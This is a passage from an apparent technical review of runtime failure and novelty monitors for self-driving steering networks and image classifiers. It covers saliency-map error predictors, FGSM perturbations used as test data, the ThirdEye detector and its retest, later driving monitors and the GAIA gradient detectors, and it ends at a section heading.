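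$$e(x) = p(x) - y$$

where $p(x)$ is PilotNet's steering angle and $y$ is the human's. A second network with the same architecture then learned to predict $e(x)$ from the map alone.

If PilotNet steers well, nearly all its steering errors are close to zero, and the second network, which predicts those errors from the saliency maps, can do well by always predicting zero. Mohseni and colleagues therefore used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce both the saliency maps and the steering errors.

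They took this idea from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, who wanted to find the situations in which simulated agents crash or fall over. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid, fell only once in about 110,000 attempts, after 300,000 attempts in training. Collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than the training itself. Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, so they trained their failure predictor on those. They explain the benefit with a simple model in which the probability of failure is a product:

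$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the difficulty of situation $x$, and $h(\theta)$ is how prone version $\theta$ of the agent is to fail. Suppose a good steering network fails on one frame in 1,000 and a weak one on one frame in 20. In 54,000 frames, the good network fails 54 times and the weak one 2,700 times, so the weak network provides 50 times as many examples for learning $g$. With this approach, Uesato and colleagues needed 198 times fewer attempts than random testing to find a crash in simulated driving, in the median case, and 3,100 times fewer to find a fall.

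Predicting a strong version's failures from those of weak versions only works if they fail in related ways, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption matters more in a car than it did in their experiments. They used the predictor to choose which situations to test, so a wrong prediction wasted a test, whereas a car that relies on the predictor for alarms can miss a failure.

The inputs also differ, because the shape of a simulated track is the same whichever agent drives on it, but a saliency map comes from the network and changes as the network improves. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) gives an example with gradient-based maps, which highlighted almost nothing for a poorly performing network but highlighted the lane markers for a better one. A predictor trained on a weak network's maps may therefore be of little use on a strong network's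 maps. Mohseni and colleagues do not make clear whether the errors in their final evaluation came from the weak PilotNet or a better one.

There is another difficulty with the error as they define it, because it has a sign. Suppose that on a certain kind of bend PilotNet steers 10 degrees too far left half the time and 10 degrees too far right the other half, and that the maps don't reveal which. A predictor trained with squared error does best by predicting the average, which is zero, so it would never raise an alarm on these bends. A predictor of the error's size would give 10 degrees every time. (If a network could predict the signed error well, one could simply subtract the prediction from the steering angle and have a better driver.)

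### Detection rates without false alarms

Mohseni and colleagues counted a frame as unsafe if PilotNet's error exceeded 5 degrees, and measured what share of these frames the predictor caught. For comparison, they trained another predictor on the camera images.

| Steering wheel angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
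| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most at small steering angles, which matter most in practice because cars mostly drive roughly straight. They made no difference in the sharpest turns, possibly because errors there were easy for both predictors to catch. PilotNet's average error grew with the steering angle, which Mohseni and colleagues think may be because it had no navigation data to show which way the driver meant to go. If errors are usually large in sharp turns, a predictor can catch most of them just by recognizing a sharp turn.

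The main gap in the published results is the lack of a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 frames are unsafe. The map predictor catches 42 of them and the image predictor catches 18. If the map predictor also flags 300 of the 900 safe frames and the image predictor flags 20, then only 12% of the map predictor's alarms are correct, against 47% of the image predictor's. These false-alarm figures are invented, but the published results don't rule them out. The image predictor could also catch more failures if it raised an alarm at a predicted error of 3 degrees instead of 5. Showing that maps are better would require comparing the two predictors at the same false-alarm rate or by AUROC.

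Mohseni and colleagues suggest that their predictor also outperforms that of Hecker and colleagues, but the two studies used different roads, measures and definitions of failure. Mohseni and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test images. If they tested the predictor on frames it had trained on, all six rates in the table are probably too high.

They call their results preliminary and planned to use more data, add rain and fog, and try other saliency methods. The 2022 survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* later repeated the finding that maps outperform raw images, but did not retest it. There seems to be no published replication.

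### Making errors with the fast gradient sign method

Chen, Yoon and Shao studied a different source of errors, adversarial examples, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020). These are images with changes too small to see that make a network predict wrongly. The network correctly predicted a steering angle of 0 degrees for one of their road photographs, but predicted 26 degrees after such a change. The authors started from the problem that a detector that only checks whether an image looks familiar can miss these errors, because the changed image looks as familiar as the original.

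The change came from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves each pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

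Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have large effects. If the model has $n$ inputs with weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. For a grey image of 60 by 160 pixels, with $m$ = 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, this is 0.02 · 0.01 · 9,600 = 1.92. If each pixel instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel, and the output would typically change by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02, roughly a hundredth as much. This is why the method is so much more damaging than random noise of the same size. In one of their experiments, it changed an image classifier's label for a photograph with $\varepsilon$ equal to the smallest step in an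 8-bit image.

For a steering network trained with squared error, the loss is $(p(x)-y)^2$, so the method pushes the predicted angle further from the correct one. The road in the picture hasn't changed, so the recorded angle is still correct. Engineers can therefore produce as many large errors of known size as they like, without waiting for the car to steer incorrectly.

### Saliency maps of perturbed images

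Researchers had already used saliency maps to detect adversarial examples for image classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), made maps by searching for a small region that lowers a class's score when blurred. These maps looked abnormal for adversarial images. Fong and Vedaldi trained a classifier on maps from 4,000 images to tell clean images from adversarial ones. It was right on 93.6% of another 1,000 images, which made it much more accurate than classifiers trained on other kinds of saliency map.

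Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, gave a classifier both the image and its gradient map. They reasoned that an attacker trying to fool both this classifier and the main network would have to alter the image so that it still matched its map. A detector that used only the main network's first-layer feature maps had caught about 99% of adversarial images, but nearly every attack aimed at both networks got past it. The existing form of this attack no longer worked directly once they added gradient maps, but an attack designed for the new detector might still work. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) describes a related method that uses the map to make a second version of the image and checks whether the network's prediction changes.

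These results suggest that saliency maps carry information about whether an output is wrong, but an attacker can make them unreliable. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) cites one study in which two inputs gave different outputs but identical maps, and another in which an attack changed the map without changing the output.

### Training the detector alongside the steering network

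The steering network of Chen and colleagues has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units and a single output, the angle. The detector has two inputs, the VisualBackProp map and the ten values in the last hidden layer. It processes them separately, joins the results, and outputs one number, $n(x)$, which should equal the size of the steering error:

$$n(x) \approx |y - p(x)|$$

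Both networks train at the same time. For each batch of images, the program goes through six steps:

1. Run the steering network to get the predicted angles $p(x)$.
2. Update the steering network to lower its error, and extract a saliency map for each image.
3. Take the ten values from the last hidden layer.
4. Run the detector on the maps and these values, and update it to bring its output closer to the actual errors.
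5. Perturb the images with the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, a value that Chen and colleagues chose because it consistently changed the predicted angle.
6. Run the perturbed images through the steering network to get new maps and hidden values, and update the detector on these as well.

The steering network doesn't learn from the perturbed images, because the aim is to detect its errors, not prevent them. Training the detector doesn't change the steering network either, so it steers exactly as well as it would without a detector.

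VisualBackProp does not use the fully connected layers, and the ten hidden values partly fix this weakness. The steering angle is a weighted sum of these values, so the detector can in effect learn which angle the network will output and whether that angle suits the map. If the map shows a bend to the right and the hidden values are typical of a sharp left turn, the detector can predict a large error. However, the detector does not receive the weights in that sum, so $n(x)$ would stay the same if someone reversed their signs after training.

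Chen and colleagues propose the usual 99th-percentile threshold for the alarm, but they found it unnecessary because familiar and novel images were so far apart in their experiments.

### Which parts of the design mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Chen and colleagues tried three variants. One used the raw image instead of the saliency map, one left the perturbed images out of training, and one trained the detector only after the steering network had finished training. In tests on perturbed images, the full design separated attacked images from training images better than any of the variants. They report histograms but no detection rates, so it is hard to say how much better it was.

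The researchers say the variant with separate training did worse because the detector had fewer kinds of error to learn from. A steering network makes large and varied errors early in training, and a detector trained alongside it gets examples of all of them. Uesato and colleagues used early versions of their agents for the same reason.

Most of the variants did equally well on images from other driving datasets. This weakens the case for using maps to recognize unfamiliar surroundings, since a detector that doesn't need most of its special parts for this task may not need the map either. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a detector with the map but without the ten hidden values, which would have shown how well the map works alone.

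### Three driving datasets

For the test on unfamiliar surroundings, Chen and colleagues used the Udacity road images and the indoor track from their 2019 study, plus a similar number of road images from the company Comma.ai. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on the other two, which gives six pairings. They compared their detector with an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, which adds a penalty to keep its codes close to a standard distribution. They trained each of these autoencoders once on raw images and once on saliency maps.

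In 28 of the 30 combinations of method and pairing, the method flagged either every image in the novel dataset or none. In the other two, it flagged 39% and 5% of the images. Chen and colleagues conclude that their detector does as well as the others here, but they grant that these datasets are relatively easy to tell apart.

An all-or-nothing result suggests that the score depends on something all images in a dataset share, such as the camera, its position or the lighting, and not on what is in each scene. The test is therefore closer to six observations per method than to tens of thousands. It gives little idea of what would happen if a car drove from a familiar street into a slightly unfamiliar one.

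The detector also learns to predict steering error, but this test counts every image from another dataset as novel, however well the network steers on it. A difficult bend on a familiar road should get a high $n(x)$, and a new road with clear markings a low one. *Position*, a paper on novelty detection for classifiers, draws the same distinction when it argues that methods based on uncertainty wrongly equate high uncertainty with novelty. By contrast, Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, consider it an advantage that their detector ignores changes that don't matter to the robot's task. Chen and colleagues could have compared $n(x)$ with the actual errors on unfamiliar roads, because all three driving datasets include recorded steering angles, but they report only whether the images were flagged.

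### Plain images that pass as familiar

In one of these comparisons, the ordinary autoencoder, trained on Udacity roads, failed to classify images of the indoor track as novel. Chen and colleagues explain that the track is much plainer than the streets of Mountain View, so the autoencoder reconstructed it with less error than its own training images.

This is the problem of blurry reconstructions again, and blur can add more error than a clear mistake in brightness. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds each patch as a uniform grey, so the error is the variance of the pixels plus the square of any mistake in their average. On a road patch with leaves and gravel, the pixels might have a standard deviation of 30, which gives an error of 900 even if the average is exactly right. On a patch of bare indoor floor, the standard deviation might be 10. Even if the autoencoder gets the average wrong by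 15, the error is only 100 + 225 = 325, so any threshold that accepts the road patch also accepts the floor.

A second alarm for unusually low errors would catch this case. But some unfamiliar places have more detail than the bare floor and less than the leafy street, so their error is normal and neither alarm would catch them.

The 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues, which used saliency maps and SSIM, flagged every image from the same indoor track. The 2020 comparison included only autoencoders trained with squared error, so it can't show whether predicting the steering error works better than the 2019 detector in its recommended form.

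### Brighter images

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a more ordinary change by gradually brightening Udacity images, up to a factor of 1.5, to imitate the way strong sunlight washes out a picture. As the images got brighter, both the steering error and $n(x)$ grew. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors didn't reflect the change, although a person can clearly see it at a factor of 1.3.

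This is better evidence than the dataset pairings because it compares the score with actual steering errors under a kind of change the detector was not trained on. However, the curves are on normalized scales, so they show that the score rises with the error but not how many bright images would have set off an alarm.

The result also fits poorly with the 2019 study, in which the same researchers preferred SSIM partly because it tolerates changes in brightness. If brightness affects steering, a detector shouldn't be too tolerant of it. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders failed because squared error isn't very sensitive to brightness. Another possibility is that an autoencoder given a brighter image rebuilds a brighter image, so the difference between the two stays about the same.

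The signal that the input had changed could come largely from the ten hidden values rather than the saliency map. In a network without bias terms, a uniform brightening by a factor of 1.3 would increase the hidden values by 30%, but VisualBackProp's final rescaling would cancel its effect on the map. A real network has bias terms, and bright pixels hit an upper limit, so the map probably changes somewhat. Testing a variant without the hidden values would have helped to show where the signal comes from.

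### From one kind of error to another

On perturbed images, Chen and colleagues found that $n(x)$ rose with the steering error as $\varepsilon$ increased. The autoencoders on raw images couldn't separate perturbed images from clean ones, and those on saliency maps did so only partly. But Chen and colleagues had trained their own detector on images perturbed by the same method as the test images, while the autoencoders had trained only on clean images. The detector may have learned to recognize the traces this method leaves in a saliency map, which wouldn't help it detect other kinds of unfamiliar input, such as a mattress in the lane.

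Even within one attack method, a detector trained on one size of perturbation may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on perturbations of four sizes. On small photographs from CIFAR-10 perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, a detector trained and tested on the smallest size was 89% accurate. One trained on the largest size was only 58% accurate on the smallest, where guessing would give about 50%. Chen and colleagues trained at $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, but the perturbation that changed the steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees was a twentieth of that size, at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001.

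Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on the other side. In *SAFE*, they trained a detector only to distinguish perturbed from clean examples of familiar objects, and report that it worked well on unfamiliar objects. The detector used a network's internal features instead of saliency maps, and the task was recognizing objects, not steering. Still, the result shows that training on artificial perturbations can sometimes substitute for training on real novelty.

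A predictor of errors may not need to look inside the network. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared failure predictors that use a driving system's internal features with predictors that use only its outputs and other readily available data. For a system that draws lane maps, the internal features gave an AUROC of 0.780 and the outputs alone gave 0.825. For a system that plans the car's path, the internal features gave 0.868 and a combination of the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path gave 0.924.

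Advani did not test saliency maps, but the same comparison would be easy to make for them. Mohseni and colleagues trained a PilotNet whose average error grew with the steering angle, so an alarm that goes off whenever the network outputs a large angle might already catch many of its failures. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested a predictor that used only the steering angle.

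## ThirdEye in simulated driving and its retest

A recording of human driving can't show when a network's steering errors would have taken the car off the road, so Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) used a simulator in *ThirdEye*. They let a steering network drive until the car left the road, then checked whether the network's saliency maps had become unusual in the seconds before. Their detector, also named ThirdEye, is trained only on normal driving, so it doesn't need examples of failures.

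This is a more direct test of whether an unusual map goes with an untrustworthy output than the earlier studies of driving maps. Two of the researchers, Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella, repeated the test with a new colleague in 2024, and the maps performed much worse.

### From a map to a single number

The network that drove the car was DAVE-2, a small steering network from the chip company NVIDIA with five convolutional layers and one output, the steering angle. For every camera frame, ThirdEye computes the attribution gradient of that angle with respect to the pixels. Because this gradient jumps whenever a ReLU unit switches on or off, ThirdEye smooths it with SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to $n$ copies of the image and averages their gradients:

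$$\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $f$ is the steering network, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, and $n$ is the number of copies, which was 20. If the gradient is (5, −1) on one side of a switch and (2, 2) on the other, and 15 of the 20 copies land on the first side, the average is (4.25, −0.25). This average shifts gradually as the image moves across the switch.

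The map has as many values as the image, and ThirdEye reduces it to one score in any of three ways:

- The average is the mean of all the values in the map.
- The change between frames is the mean difference between the current map and the previous one. Stocco and colleagues expected maps that change often to be a sign of trouble.
- The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving, with a code of only two numbers and squared error as the measure.

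The argument for using the average was that the map is bright along the edges of the lane in normal driving, but becomes fainter and more scattered before a failure. Fainter pixels would lower the average, yet the alarm goes off only when the score is too high. Scattering can raise the average by spreading the brightness over more pixels. For example, 100 pixels with a value of 1 add up to 100, while 1,000 pixels with a value of 0.3 add up to 300. Since the average caught most failures, scattering probably affected it more than faintness did.

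The published formula for the change between frames averages signed pixel differences, so increases and decreases cancel. If a map's only bright spot jumps from the left lane marking to the right one, the average difference is zero. The fitted scores were all positive, so the program presumably removes the signs at some point, but the formula doesn't show where. The score would reflect the jump only if the signs were removed from each pixel's difference before averaging.

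### A threshold from normal laps

One odd frame rarely makes a car leave the road, so ThirdEye groups the scores into short windows and keeps either the maximum or the mean of each. The maximum worked much better. To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues recorded laps in sunny weather, as in the network's training, and fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the window scores. The threshold is the value that 5% of scores from the fitted distribution would exceed.

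Stocco and Calzana had introduced this step for SelfOracle, their detector based on the reconstruction error of camera images. They reasoned that if each pixel's error is roughly normally distributed, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution. One of their fitted curves had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038. With that curve, a threshold of about 0.056 would give false alarms 5% of the time, and raising it to about 0.065 would reduce that to 1%.

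A fitted curve can give a threshold for false-alarm rates too low to measure in a few laps, if it fits well at the extreme end. But the argument about squared errors doesn't apply to ThirdEye's average or its change between frames. Stocco and colleagues justify using the Gamma distribution for these scores only by noting that they are positive.

A 5% rate is also rather high for a car. With windows of about one second, it means about three false alarms per minute of normal driving.

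### Catching 98% of failures

Stocco and colleagues collected failures in three ways, all in Udacity's driving simulator with the car at 30 miles per hour. The first benchmark has 21 laps in extreme conditions, with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination. The second has 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten strengths, without the drastic change in light. The third has 20 laps in sunny weather, driven by versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate mistakes in their training, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate.

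The car left the road 349 times. About two thirds of these failures came from the faulty networks, which averaged 11 or 12 per lap. Many of those failures were therefore repeats by the same network on the same track.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the alarm went off in a one-second window one, two or three seconds beforehand. At this speed, three seconds is about 40 metres, which earlier work with the simulator had judged enough to avoid the failure. When the alarm was based on the change between frames and used the maximum of each window, it caught 99% of failures on average and 98% at three seconds, which is the study's headline result.

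Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 44%. It would be far lower for a network that fails less often, because false alarms would still occur about three times per minute.

To combine the two figures, Stocco and colleagues used the F3 score:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,P\,R}{9P+R}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of failures caught. The score gives recall more weight, on the grounds that missing a failure is much worse than warning unnecessarily. On the faulty networks, ThirdEye had a precision of 69% and a recall of 100%, so F3 is (10 · 0.69 · 1)/(9 · 0.69 + 1) = 0.96, or 96 on a scale of 100. If precision were 100% and recall 69%, F3 would be 71.

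ThirdEye's average F3 over the three benchmarks was 85, against 57 for SelfOracle, but SelfOracle's figure is probably too low. Its published F3 in extreme conditions is 33, while its average precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68. The 33 looks like a copying error, because SelfOracle's F3 values at one, two and three seconds (33, 32 and 33) are identical to those for the version that uses the mean of each window, even though the two versions differ in precision and recall. Averaging over very uneven conditions could also produce a gap like this. With 68 instead of 33, SelfOracle's overall average would be about 69, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to about 16.

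### The retest

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle again on recordings from the same three benchmarks, with 265 failures. It also tested deep ensembles, which don't use saliency maps. A deep ensemble is several copies of the steering network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Every copy processes each image, and the variance of their steering angles is the novelty score.

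For instance, five networks might give angles of 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 degrees on a familiar road, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.4. On an unfamiliar road, they might give −8, 5, 0, 12 and 1, with the same mean but a variance of 42.8. Training makes the networks' answers more alike on familiar images but constrains them less on others.

Grewal and colleagues changed the evaluation in two ways that affect the older detectors. First, they computed the frame rate of each recording. The 2022 study had used 15-frame windows throughout, which could cover different amounts of time because the recordings came from different machines at different frame rates. Second, they set each detector's threshold where it performed best, instead of using the 95th percentile for all of them. These thresholds were the 95th percentile for ThirdEye, the 99th for SelfOracle, and the 99.9th for the ensembles.

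| F3 score | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 | 5 networks | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 80 | 33 | 66 | 92 | 87 | 100 |
| Moderate weather | 80 | 69 | 47 | 76 | 89 | 90 |
| Faulty networks | 96 | 69 | 84 | 57 | 93 | 93 |
| Average | 85 | 57 | 66 | 75 | 90 | 94 |

ThirdEye went from first place to last. On average it still caught 88% of failures, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The F3 score gives little weight to false alarms, so an F3 of 66 is less impressive than it may sound. If a fifth of the windows in a test come before a failure, an alarm that is always on has 20% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F3 of 71.

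The best-threshold rule inflates every method's score, since the researchers could choose the threshold only by looking at how the detectors did on the test failures. It probably inflates the ensembles' scores most, because Grewal and colleagues tried 30 ensembles and reported the three best configurations, while ThirdEye and SelfOracle ran in one configuration each. But selection alone probably doesn't explain why an ensemble of five networks beat ThirdEye by 21 points in extreme conditions and 42 in moderate weather. It could more easily explain the ensemble's 9-point lead on the faulty networks.

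In extreme conditions, only 42% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were correct, and SelfOracle did better.

Failures were also harder to predict further ahead. In moderate weather, ThirdEye and SelfOracle each caught 62% of failures three seconds before they happened, and even 50 networks caught only 70%. Some of these failures may have had no visible cause that early.

### Bad weather and faulty networks

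The averages combine opposite results. SelfOracle beat ThirdEye by 26 points in extreme conditions and 29 in moderate weather, but ThirdEye beat SelfOracle by 27 points on the faulty networks.

SelfOracle is weak there because its score depends only on the camera image, and a sunny road looks the same whether a good or a bad network is about to steer. A saliency map also depends on the network's weights. Even a linear model's gradient map, which is the same with or without snow, changes when the weights change. In one of the 2022 recordings, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove the car straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's rose above its threshold only after the car had left the road and the camera showed something unusual.

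This is the best evidence so far that maps can provide information beyond the image itself. Their practical value is less clear, because both studies set the threshold using laps driven by a healthy version of DAVE-2. ThirdEye therefore compared a faulty network's maps with those of a good one. A company that unknowingly put a faulty network in its cars would set the threshold using that network's own maps, so ThirdEye would treat their oddities as normal.

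The alarm may also have responded to the fault in general more than to the approaching failure. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the faulty networks are always highly uncertain internally, which would explain why ThirdEye did about as well three seconds before a failure as one second before. An alarm that rang for the whole lap would catch every failure. Whether precision would reveal this depends on where false alarms are counted, and the 2022 study counts them on normal laps but also describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. A clearer test would compare the seconds before a failure with stretches where the same faulty network drove well.

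The ensembles complicate the explanation further. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake and describe no ensembles of faulty ones, so healthy networks apparently scored the images recorded while a faulty network was driving. Five of them still reached an F3 of 93. If so, the images contained a warning that SelfOracle missed. A car heading straight into a bend has an unusual view of the road, and good networks may differ on how to recover from it. ThirdEye's maps could have reflected the same unusual view. Computing a healthy network's maps on these recordings would show how much of the signal came from the fault itself.

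Only 12% of ThirdEye's alarms in moderate weather were correct, and the reason is less clear. Falling snow and rain change the image from frame to frame, so a score based on changes in the saliency map might rise even while the car drives well, but Grewal and colleagues did not test this.

### The cost of a map for every frame

In 2022, Stocco and colleagues argued for saliency maps partly because methods that measure a network's uncertainty needed a lot of computation and required changing or retraining the network. In the retest, however, ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. On a desktop processor without a graphics card, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of 50 took 17.7 and SelfOracle took 12.8. Grewal and colleagues don't specify the size of the ensemble they compared with ThirdEye, but even if it had five networks, ThirdEye would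 take about a quarter of a second per image, or process about four images a second. SelfOracle's recordings in the same simulator ran at 10 to 13 images a second.

Much of the computation probably comes from SmoothGrad, which calculates 20 gradients for every frame. VisualBackProp needs only the feature maps from a single run, so using it instead might make ThirdEye faster, though it might also change the detection scores. ThirdEye still has the advantage of needing no extra training, because it works with the network already in the car, while an ensemble requires several trained networks.

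Both studies cover one small network that keeps to its lane at a constant speed in one simulator, and both research teams warn that the results may not carry over to other systems. The alarm didn't trigger any action in either study, so the results don't show how many failures a warning would have prevented.

### Monitors since the retest

Later work has moved to larger driving systems, and much of it doesn't use saliency maps. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) use the car's speed, turning rate, position and distance from other road users to find near misses in simulated city traffic. Their program then makes small changes to these moments and reruns them to see whether the car crashes. It found 38% more collisions than a version that chose the moments with SelfOracle. Choosing moments with SelfOracle found about twice as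 many collisions as choosing them at random for one of the two driving systems, but barely more for the other. The paper cites ThirdEye but doesn't test it.

*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that combines signals from the modules of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In simulated driving, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught more of the risky frames than the best competing monitor, by 37.8 percentage points on the highway and 29.8 in the city. Its median warning came 4.2 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.8 in the city, and it ran in 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Fixing the false-alarm rate makes these comparisons easier to interpret than ThirdEye's F3 scores.

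*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also looks inside the driving network, but with less computation. It describes a simple monitor trained on the network's internal values for other road users, the car itself and the road. Two seconds before a failure, the monitor had an AUROC of 83.3% on one driving system, against 71.5% for a monitor based on consistency over time, and it added less than 3% to the running time. Internal access may not have been necessary, however. In Advani's audit, monitors without it did better across many definitions of failure, including some that depended on road geometry they had no access to. Liang and colleagues tested three driving systems, including VAD, the path planner in that audit, but the two studies used different definitions of failure, so their scores aren't comparable.

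Saliency maps also have a less demanding use in testing. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of ThirdEye's creators, uses the maps to decide which part of a test to change. For driving, it reshapes the simulated road near the places that most influence the steering. It found up to 27% more failures than a method that makes random changes, and found them up to twice as fast. In this use, a misleading map only wastes a test, and the map doesn't have to be ready within a fraction of a second.

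The closest successor to ThirdEye is *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), which applies the idea to systems that plan a car's path from six cameras. It measures how heavily a planned path depends on a few parts of the images, both within each camera's view and across all six. On recorded drives, these measures correlated with errors in the planned path and predicted the risk of collision for three planners, including on examples not used to develop them. Each map requires running the planner many times, which is too slow for a moving car. The paper proposes trying gradient-based maps, but ThirdEye already used these, and averaging 20 of them per frame was too slow even for a small steering network.

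## GAIA and abnormal attribution gradients in image classifiers

Two of ThirdEye's three scores were simple statistics of a gradient map and needed no autoencoder. *GAIA* (Jinggang Chen, Junjie Li and colleagues, 2023) goes further, describing two detectors for image classifiers that work without a saliency map. Both compute attribution gradients at the classifier's internal feature maps and reduce them directly to a novelty score. GAIA-Z counts the nonzero gradients, and GAIA-A looks for unusual averages. Neither needs training or stored familiar images, although an engineer still needs some familiar images to set the threshold.

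The researchers noticed that when a network trained on ImageNet was given photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, its saliency maps made no sense. They looked for the cause in the gradients themselves. This avoids the need to choose a measure such as SSIM to compare two maps, but it also ignores where the gradients are. If all the non-zero gradients moved from the dog in a photograph to the lawn, neither their count nor their average would change.

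### Counting gradients that are not zero

Write $A^{kl}$ for the $k$-th feature map in layer $l$, with $W \times H$ positions, and $S_c$ for the score of the predicted class before the softmax. GAIA-Z computes the share of positions with a non-zero gradient:

$$d_{kl}=\frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j):\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}}\neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

The researchers observed far fewer zeros for novel images than for familiar ones, especially in deep layers, so a high share counts as a sign of novelty. Suppose a familiar and a novel image give these gradients in one 3 by 3 feature map:

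$$\text{familiar: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.8&0.3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{novel: }\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.2&0\\0.05&0.1&-0.1\\0&0.2&-0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Two of the nine entries in the familiar grid are non-zero, a share of 0.22. In the novel grid, seven of the nine are non-zero, a share of 0.78. The familiar gradients have a larger absolute total (1.1 against 0.8), but GAIA-Z does not take size into account.

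A real network has hundreds or thousands of feature maps. GAIA-Z combines their shares with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares:

$$s(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{k} d_{kl}^2}$$

If the network had just one more feature map, with shares of 1/9 for the familiar image and 5/9 for the novel one, the scores would be √(2² + 1²)/9 = 0.25 and √(7² + 5²)/9 = 0.96. Squaring gives more weight to feature maps with a high share. The researchers found that this worked much better than a plain sum, in which many small values from the shallow layers together outweigh the extreme ones.

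### What the theory shows

In a ReLU network, the zeros come from units that are off. A feature-map value has a gradient of exactly zero if every route from it to the network's output passes through a unit that is off, or through a max-pooling neighbourhood where another position has the largest value. Otherwise its gradient is almost certainly nonzero, because the contributions of different routes rarely cancel exactly. GAIA-Z therefore mostly records which units are on, and two images with the same activation pattern get the same GAIA-Z score, however different they are.

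At the end of the network, a detector might not need the gradient. ResNet-34, one of the networks tested, averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages into a linear layer. Just before the final ReLU, the gradient is non-zero exactly where a unit is active, so the share of non-zero gradients equals the share of active units. Just after the ReLU, the gradient depends only on fixed weights, as with Grad-CAM on such networks, so almost none of its values are zero for any image. A detector that only counted active units would be a useful comparison.

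*GAIA* supports the method with a proposition about attribution. It writes the difference between the class score for an image's feature values $z$ and the score when all of them are zero as a Taylor expansion, a sum of terms built from derivatives of the score. Some terms involve one feature and others involve several together, and different attribution methods divide these terms among the features in different ways. If the derivative with respect to feature $z_i$ is zero throughout, then every term that contains $z_i$ is zero too, and so is the feature's attribution $\alpha_i$:

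$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i}=0\ \text{ throughout}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha_i=0$$

This correctly explains what a zero means, but not why novel images should produce fewer zeros. The finding that they do remains an observation about particular networks. It would be just as easy to justify expecting more zeros, because a novel image lacks the patterns that the filters learned, so fewer units switch on.

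The proposition also needs the derivative to be zero throughout, whereas GAIA-Z checks it only at the image itself. Consider a network with one input, f(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). At z = 2 both units are on and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is 0. But f(2) = 1 and f(0) = 0, and the input is responsible for the whole difference. A zero gradient at one point can therefore belong to a feature that matters a great deal. (The Taylor expansion itself suits ReLU networks badly, because all their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the expansion misses every unit that switches between the image and the zero baseline.)

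### Unusual channel averages

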